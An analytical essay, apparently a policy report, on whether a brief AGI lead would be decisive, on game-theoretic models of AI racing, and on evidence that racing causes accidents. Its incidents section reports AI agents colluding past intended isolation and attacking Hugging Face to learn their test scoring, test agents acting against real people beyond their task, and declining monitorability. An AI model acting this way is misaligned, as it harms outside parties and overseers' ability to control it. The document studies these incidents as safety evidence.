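The case for racing to build AGI assumes that a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world. In that case, it would matter enormously if China began an all-out push and other governments noticed a few months late. But if such a short lead would not be decisive, it would be hard to justify risking a catastrophe to avoid coming second.

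### How a few months could become decisive

People who expect the first to build advanced AI to dominate usually predict an intelligence explosion. In their scenario, a laboratory runs many thousands of copies of an AI that can do AI research, and its lead grows from months to years. Its government then uses the resulting systems to design weapons that can defeat its rival's nuclear forces. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes Aschenbrenner's version, in which sensors would find the rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones would disable them.

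How much the leader's advantage in capability grows depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two laboratories make the same progress but one stays three months behind the other, and that the research ability of each laboratory's systems takes six months to double the first time. If every later doubling takes 70 per cent as long as the one before, then 19 months after the leader starts, it has completed eight doublings and the follower four, so the leader's systems are roughly sixteen times as capable. If every later doubling instead takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, both laboratories have completed two doublings by then.

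Nobody knows whether the first to build advanced AI would dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up to it. They add that AI systems might overcome this by finding more efficient algorithms, unless those discoveries also become harder to make.

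Even very fast research might not turn a short lead in AI into dominance. According to Aschenbrenner, the coalition that crushed Iraq in 1991 had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of progress in a decade "seems likely" if nobody agrees to slow AI down. At ten times the ordinary pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. Research would have to go 80 times as fast for that lead to equal 20 years. An AI might therefore let its owner dominate a rival that has today's systems, but not one that is only slightly behind.

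### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

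AI could write most of the code for a research project without speeding up the research much. If programming took 40 per cent of the project's time, a machine that did all of it instantly would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. To make research 80 times as fast, AI would have to eliminate all but about 1 per cent of the time it takes.

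In late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is compatible with the October report. The term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could contribute a great deal to each new model while the overall pace of progress stayed the same, for example because the remaining problems were harder. Progress may also have sped up during the autumn. The October report is better evidence because it is based on measurements, but it covers only one company.

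Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, tested whether AI could replace its staff. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet automate the organisation (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The results are weak evidence of how well the models can train other models, but they suggest that AI still cannot do all the non-programming work that research involves.

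### How far behind the followers are

The public data don't show competitors falling further behind the leaders, which we would expect if self-improvement were giving the leaders a runaway advantage. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best model anyone could download, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models available to the public. That is the time since a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, first matched Kimi's score on a common index. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model was 177 days behind.

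Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models learn to complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models do. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more for military power. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, bases its estimate on a comparison of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with the best closed models.

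A lead in AI hacking abilities may last only months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave only trusted defenders access to it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that about five months later GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong abilities of this kind.

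These figures may understate the American lead. Leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, and Raschka notes that these laboratories may have reached the scores earlier in private. Chinese laboratories may also have better private models, so the true gap could be wider or narrower. Well-known tests may also make the followers look closer than they are. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

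A country also needs enough computing power to run the models it builds. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, in Scientific American, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because demand had overwhelmed its capacity. If automated researchers come to do most AI research, a country that can run only a seventh as many of them will be further behind than a comparison of the countries' best models would show.

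One way followers can still catch up is to steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three. Brundage argues in the Perry World House collection that other states will therefore stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running AI. A thief would also need engineers who could improve the stolen model.

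A follower can also train its models on a rival's outputs, but only with access to the rival's system. A laboratory can prevent this by keeping its best models internal, though they could still be stolen. Followers can also copy published methods that others have shown to work. The newsletter Interconnects described Kimi K3 as the work of a laboratory that was good at scaling up known methods, and judged that the model had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Followers would find it much harder to keep up with a company that ran an intelligence explosion in secret, with far better security than companies have now.

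### From better models to weapons

Even a country with a large lead in AI would have to turn that lead into military power before it could dominate others. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2023) compares AI with electricity, another general-purpose technology, meaning one used in nearly every industry. Such technologies change warfare slowly because armies and factories must reorganise around them. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, so a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI into dominance quickly.

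The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar argument in the Perry World House collection. Even if an AI produced a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, people would still have to set up factories and make thousands of small decisions about production, and the armed forces would have to make thousands more before using the drones. People and departments with conflicting interests would argue over many of these decisions. Fearon concludes that the most important military effects may depend on which country can best use AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient. That country need not be the one that built AGI first, and China's manufacturing capacity could give it an advantage even if it came second.

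Unlike electricity, AGI could plan the factories that use it and, with good enough robots, work in them, so the history of electricity is a poor guide to a world in which robots build most things. But it may be a good guide to the first few months after AGI arrives, when those robots and factories would not yet exist. A country with a three-month lead has only those months. The main exception is cyberattacks, which need no new factories.

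### What nuclear weapons would still deter

Fearon thinks that nuclear weapons would prevent domination even if AI gave one country much better conventional forces. He argues that nuclear weapons changed warfare because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. AI could reverse this only by making possible either a near-perfect defence or a first strike that disarmed the enemy.

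A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, independently of the others, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one survived. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Fearon notes, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs across the border the way traffickers smuggle drugs.

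Some countermeasures would themselves be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib warn that frightened governments might authorise more people to launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. Either would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. New defences also take time to build, so a country surprised by a rival's intelligence explosion would have to rely on its existing forces. Those might well be enough, since submarines are already hard to find and no hacker can directly reach weapons that are not connected to a network.

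Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can define it. Something may be hard to conceive of and still be likely, they argue. They compare humans speculating whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon calls arguments that allow AI any power consistent with physics "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He says that if AI could do anything, racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. This is a good answer to people who want to win the race, but it will not reassure those who fear superintelligence whoever builds it.

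Deterrence also protects some countries much better than others. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a far larger economy, but it cannot safely invade and has not been able to make the government give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can beat a stronger one. But few governments would accept much risk of nuclear war over somebody else's territory. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine and probably would not stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They expect if the United States lost the race while deterrence held, it could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory.

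A country with a large lead might therefore dominate states that have no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to risk nuclear war for them. It might also reduce its main rival's influence without attacking it. Delaney counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if it merely stops being a great power, which could happen even if its missiles still worked. These losses would be serious, but much less severe than the permanent world dictatorship that Aschenbrenner fears.

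### If the lead is brief, lasting or impossible to predict

If a lead lasts only a few months and followers can catch up, a country can recover from coming second, whereas extinction is permanent. That makes it much harder to justify accepting a higher risk of extinction to come first. A brief lead can still do good. Fasano and colleagues report that while Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Using a lead this way also protects people in other countries and does not require trying to dominate them.

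The case for preventing a Chinese victory is strongest if the winner's lead would be lasting and decisive. But an American victory would then be just as lasting, so supporters of racing would have to show that American power would remain accountable, including to people who cannot vote in American elections.

Nobody yet knows whether a lead would be decisive, so governments have to weigh the chance that it would be. In the invented case discussed earlier, racing raises the chance of an American victory by ten percentage points and the chance of losing control by one. If the winner were certain to dominate, racing would improve the world's prospects if the gap in value between an American and a Chinese victory was more than a tenth of the gap between a Chinese victory and a loss of control. If the winner had only a one-in-five chance of dominating, and it otherwise made no difference who won,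 the first gap would have to be more than half the second. With a one-in-ten chance, it would have to be larger than the second.

People who think Chinese domination would be nearly as bad as extinction could therefore support racing even if they thought the leader was fairly unlikely to gain a decisive advantage. But they could not treat the danger of losing control of AI as fixed, because the rapid progress that would make a short lead decisive would probably also increase that danger.

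A mistaken belief that the winner will dominate could still lead governments to race, or even to launch a preventive attack. Frelinger and Mueller attribute the danger of an all-out race to expectations of an overwhelming and enduring advantage. A country that fears domination can reduce the danger by making its nuclear forces harder to destroy and its AI models harder to steal. Both measures would help whether leads are brief or lasting, and neither requires releasing AI systems before they are safe.

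## What game theory says about racing under shared risk

People who warn about AI often hope that governments will slow down once they understand how bad a catastrophe would be. Greater danger makes competitors more careful in some game-theoretic models but has no effect on them in another. The results differ mainly because the models are built on different assumptions about whether a rival might hold back and whether the world is any safer when only one side races.

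### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Most later models start from this one. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is low, cutting corners on safety affects who wins more than skill does.

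Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the gap in value between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and disaster, so it need not involve hatred. A country that values victory at 10, defeat at −10 and disaster at −100 has an e of about 0.18. If it came to think that disaster was twice as bad, at −200, e would fall to about 0.10.

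Suppose n teams are racing and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won one time in n without the cut, and the cut makes those wins more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if µ/(en) is above 1. When µ/(en) is below 1, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), so it rises with the number of teams and with enmity (e), and falls as skill matters more (higher µ).

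A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the best team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, because a larger cut would be needless and a smaller one would invite a challenge. When µ is 1, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
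|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every case here, and adding teams raises it. But adding teams can lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners under those conditions, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

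Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take more risk. However, *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that the model is static. Each team chooses once, so no team can watch another and respond.

### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two countries. Each develops AI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war.

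If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This raises its expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also lowers that payoff by c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, neither country gains by abandoning mutual restraint, so restraint is stable.

Restraint can be stable even when the danger is smaller than the first-mover advantage. A danger half as large as the advantage is always enough, because accelerating can never raise a country's chance of winning by more than 0.5. As an invented example, let A be 12, B be 2 and x be 0.2. Winning is then worth 10 more than losing, but accelerating is worth only 3, so restraint is stable if c is above 3.

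If one country accelerates, both suffer the loss c whether or not the other joins in. Joining in therefore brings the same gain of 3 and no additional loss, so mutual racing is stable however large c is. When c is large enough, mutual restraint is stable too, which makes this an assurance game.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result in terms of probability. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and a 1 per cent chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold, but it does affect how much each side must trust the other.

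Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same danger. If they don't, the less worried one decides the outcome, so convincing only one government of the danger is not enough to prevent a race. If, in the example above, Washington put c at 4 and Beijing put it at 2, Beijing would accelerate whatever Washington did, and Washington, expecting this, would accelerate as well.

The RAND report also has a version in which AGI may arrive in any of many rounds, and each country earns something from AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if careful development earns more during those rounds, but speed may well earn more, since the company with the newest model tends to attract customers. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round and accelerating alone earns 0.5 more per round than mutual restraint. If each country must choose one pace and stick to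 it, c has to exceed 7.5 instead of 3. Ordinary profits could therefore undermine restraint long before AGI is close.

Each country can discourage the other from racing by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. This can sustain restraint if AGI is distant enough and both countries do better under mutual restraint than in a mutual race, but only if each can detect what the other is doing.

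### How the catastrophe cancels out

Tan's argument that a shared catastrophe drops out of each country's decision rests on a comparison of two payoffs. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each country, and I the cost of deploying. The country that deploys first is the leader, and the other gets a share, S, of the prize. Their expected payoffs are:

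- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), but the leader expects a net benefit only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). The "suicide region", where countries deploy at an expected loss, lies between these two values.

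The region can be wide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying lowers a country's payoff by 1, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a catastrophe lowers each country's payoff by 100, and the follower gets no prize. A country would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but leading brings a net benefit only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. If the catastrophe lowered payoffs by 200, the second threshold would rise to 51.25 and the first would stay at 1.25, so more deployments would be harmful but none would be prevented.

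For this reason Tan expects a "warning shot", a limited disaster that people survive, to do little to slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. It might even speed the race up. If a country thinks that its own system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30 per cent chance, the two losses no longer cancel. Deploying first then reduces the country's expected loss by 10, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to hurry. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning behind it in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. Two rivals can each believe that their own system is the safer one, although at least one of them must be wrong.

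The losses also don't cancel out if only one side bears them. In an earlier model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), disaster strikes only the participants who ignore safety, so the danger gives participants a reason to be careful. Even then, the danger may have to be large to deter recklessness. In the game used by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a reckless player also bears its own risk. If each player must always be safe or always be unsafe, mutual caution is stable only once that risk can exceed about 52 per cent, and mutual recklessness remains stable up to about 92 per cent.

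Tan's comparison also holds π fixed at the moment of decision. In the same model, safety research raises π over time, so both countries would be safer if both waited. The comparison leaves out this benefit only because Tan assumes that the rival will not wait.

### Liability and a shared prize

One of Tan's two proposals for changing the payoffs is a penalty that only the leader pays, so that it does not cancel out. Before deploying, a developer would deposit collateral with an independent custodian, and would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the penalty should be 2D, where D is the loss each of the two countries would suffer in a catastrophe. Facing a penalty equal to their combined loss, a leader would deploy only if the two countries together expected to gain. The penalty would have to be larger if the calculation included other countries'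 losses.

Tan admits that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller penalty would still discourage some dangerous deployments, and for accidents that people would survive, collateral worth twice the damage might be affordable. The sum could also be lower than Tan's formula suggests. In his equations, the leader pays the penalty only if the system turns out to be misaligned, but under his proposal, the leader forfeits the collateral for any uncertified deployment. In the example where a catastrophe costs 100 and the chance of misalignment is one in five, a penalty due only after misalignment must be 200, while one the leader is certain to pay need only be 40.

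It would be harder to find a custodian that could keep the United States' or China's money against that country's will. Tan also concedes that a country might consider losing the money a reasonable price for total dominance.

His other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" that would commit the winner to distributing part of its profits from AI. If the follower gets half, a country has nothing to gain by coming first. Tan's formula for the necessary share is (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D), which comes to about 49 per cent in the same example. A smaller share achieves little. If the follower got 40 per cent, a country would rather lead than follow once the prize was worth 6.25, compared with 1.25 without sharing, but the two countries together would not benefit from deployment until it was worth 51.25.

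*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) had earlier added such a clause to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where sharing the prize amounts to lowering enmity. The clause works only if the winner keeps its promise to share. That promise is least credible when the prize is most valuable, because a country with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay. Even if it paid, money might not make up for the other country's loss of independence.

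### A worked example

The RAND report and Tan seem to disagree about whether danger deters countries from racing, but a single example can produce both results. Suppose, for illustration, that an AGI has a 0.2 chance of causing a catastrophe, which would reduce each country's payoff by 100, and that a safe victory is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Deploying does not itself reduce a country's payoff, and a country that deploys comes first.

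A country that deploys has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. If it waits and the rival deploys, its expected payoff is −20. If neither deploys, it gets 0. If the rival is certain to deploy, deploying is better by 8 however large the loss from a catastrophe, which is Tan's result. If the rival is certain to wait, waiting is better by 12 and the margin grows with that loss, which is the RAND result.

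A real government would be unsure what its rival will do. If it thinks the rival will deploy with probability q, waiting is worth −20q, so deploying is better only if q is above 0.6. Changing the assumptions changes that threshold:

| Assumption | How likely the rival must be to deploy before deploying is better |
|---|---|
| The original example | 60% |
| A catastrophe costs 200 | 80% |
| A catastrophe costs 1,000 | 96% |
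| A safe rival victory costs the loser 10 | 43% |
| The rival's system carries a 0.3 risk | 40% |
| The rival's system carries a 0.1 risk | Waiting is always better |

Greater danger therefore deters a government from racing, unless it is almost certain that its rival will go ahead. A warning shot could help by making catastrophe look worse and by making each government think the other had become more cautious. Telling a government that its rival will never stop removes the uncertainty this deterrence depends on.

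In the last row of the table, waiting is better even against a rival that is sure to deploy. The rival's system might carry a risk of only 0.1 because, with nobody chasing it, the rival takes more time over safety. Waiting then yields −10, while deploying yields −12. But this result is sensitive to how bad defeat is. If a safe rival victory left the loser worse off by more than about 2.2, deploying would again be better.

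The LessWrong post describes another way a second racer might add to the danger, which is that the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe. If it could, holding back can be the best choice whatever the rival does.

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of loss of control. Under one set of assumptions, two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest can sustain mutual restraint once loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, a country should pause even if its rival races. However, the model gives the pausing country an 18 per cent chance of still winning safely. If pausing meant certain defeat, it would not reduce the danger, and it would not be justified however bad the catastrophe. The case for pausing alone therefore depends on whether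 the pause would make the world safer.

### When competitors can change speed

In Tan's model, countries make one irreversible decision. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead study two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. They suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate. While the more capable firm's AI is ahead of that research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

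Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of AI development. Assume that the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If that risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent mutual restraint is not. If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable. If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and permanent racing by both firms is not. For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

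In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger can deter the leader from racing even when its rival always races, because the leader determines how far AI is ahead of safety research. If the leader slows to the pace of safety research, neither firm is in danger until the follower overtakes it. In Tan's model, waiting gives no safe time. A country with a lead of several months is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, and one with a lead of a few days is closer to Tan's.

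In the cooperative outcome, the leader gives up its lead to get this safety. It lets the follower catch up, and then both advance together at the pace of safety research. A government that mainly feared disaster might accept that, but one that wanted dominance would not.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain when the risk is moderate. Suppose safety research moves half as fast as AI could, and each firm can hide its progress for six months. A firm that cheated would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival could respond. *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, finds that information is dangerous, but the teams in its model choose only once, so they can use information to cut corners and not to punish cheating. Governments that watch each other for years can do both. Tan thinks openness would calm the early stages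 of a race but might destabilise the end, when a country that sees its rival about to deploy could rush out an unsafe system.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each country as one decision-maker. The RAND report assumes that governments can set the pace for their companies. Restraint is more fragile when there are many companies. In the worked example, a developer should deploy if the chance that somebody else will deploy exceeds 60 per cent. If five competitors each have an independent 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that at least one deploys is 67 per cent, which is enough to pass that threshold. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with the related result that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

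Elections may also push leaders toward racing. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president's party has to win an election every four years, so it may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, impatient competitors find restraint harder to sustain, and a leader who wants a success before the next election is impatient in this sense.

Real deployment is also more gradual than a single decision to release AGI. Companies test systems, sell limited versions and sometimes withdraw them. Abraham and colleagues suggest that small accidents could cause a public backlash that slows the developer that rushed, and that followers might benefit from the leader's work. Either would reduce the reward for speed. Sabotage, another omission, makes the outlook worse. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026)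 includes it among the choices open to the United States and China. In his basic model, the two countries would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other.

Finally, governments in these models are self-interested. A government that cared about foreigners would consider catastrophe worse, but this wouldn't affect its choice if its rival were certain to deploy and the risk were the same either way. The result can change if a government thinks it is worse to cause a catastrophe than to fail to prevent one. That extra moral weight counts only against deploying, so it works like Tan's penalty. In the worked example, deploying is better by 8 when the rival is certain to deploy, so a government would wait if it gave the extra moral consideration an expected weight of more than 8.

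## Evidence that racing causes accidents or war

Models of a race assume that competitors give up safety for speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a "central assumption" of their argument, and support it by citing earlier authors, including Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. But a mathematical model can't show that real companies and armies behave this way. By late 2026 there was plenty of evidence that advanced AI can be unsafe, but much less that rivalry between nations makes it less safe. An accident at an American laboratory does not by itself show that rivalry has this effect.

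### The accidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. The attackers seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test would score them, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

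Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so their figures are approximate. They investigated what the agents in the test did, but not how OpenAI came to run the test as it did. We therefore can't tell from their findings whether a company in less of a hurry would have noticed the impossible tasks or isolated the agents properly.

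Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic did not notice one case, from January, for more than six months. After finding it, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Haste can lead to this kind of misconfiguration, but people also make such mistakes when they aren't rushing, so these cases alone don't show that racing was the cause.

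An organisation can have an AI accident without racing anyone. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body with nothing to sell, was testing Claude Mythos 5 when agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its work around the start of October. Competition may still have contributed to the accident, since the model came from a company with many competitors. Stopping tests for weeks was also easier for AISI than it would be for a company, because AISI had no customers to lose.

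Outside reviewers have been only partly reassuring about the companies' precautions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though the reviewers write that they changed none of their conclusions.

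METR had access to much more private data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as a blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

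Supervising AI is also getting harder. In the AISI study *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties of frontier models that let people catch an agent doing something undesirable. They found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The reason Jurkovic and colleagues give for their low estimate matters to the argument about racing. If limited ability is what keeps today's systems from causing a catastrophe, that protection will disappear as the systems improve, and a race would make them improve faster. Careful development would also remove it, but would leave more time to build other safeguards.

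### Companies under pressure

The evidence consists of companies' written policies and their actions, because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would compare the same laboratory with and without a foreign competitor.

Some safety policies allow a company to loosen its requirements in response to a competitor. In April 2025, OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, and to make it only if it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

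The argument for this clause is decent when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get help from a competitor's model, a company does little to stop them by withholding its own. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger from the first. A clause that treats the two dangers alike lets a company be careless about loss of control, where its restraint would do the most good.

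Anthropic has also loosened its commitments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relates a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the AI companies, that the third version of the company's safety policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In November, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down.

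At least one AI company has shortened its safety testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers days to look for dangers in its newest models, down from months previously. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may be true, but automated tests find only the problems they were designed to find, and some dangers take a person weeks to think of.

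None of this establishes that rivalry with China was the cause. OpenAI's clause applies to any developer, and its closest competitors, including Anthropic and Google, are American. Sam Altman's reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 is closer to evidence of a Chinese effect, since he promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward. But he welcomed DeepSeek as "a new competitor", as he might have welcomed an American company. An earlier release is also not necessarily less safe.

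An agreement with Beijing would do little to ease competition between two companies in San Francisco, but an American law could bind both without Beijing's consent. National rivalry may still matter indirectly if it discourages the American government from passing such a law.

Competition can also encourage safety. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for the rest. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei lists several steps Anthropic has taken, including delaying the release of Mythos, filtering its models heavily against biological weapons and supporting a California safety law. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps cost real money. But by Amodei's own account, the strategy works far better for a company at the frontier, so a company that follows it always has a reason to keep up, even when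 it ought to stop.

As a counter-example, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. A company that cared only about catching up would have kept the higher score, and so would a government that controlled the company and wanted the strongest possible cyberweapon.

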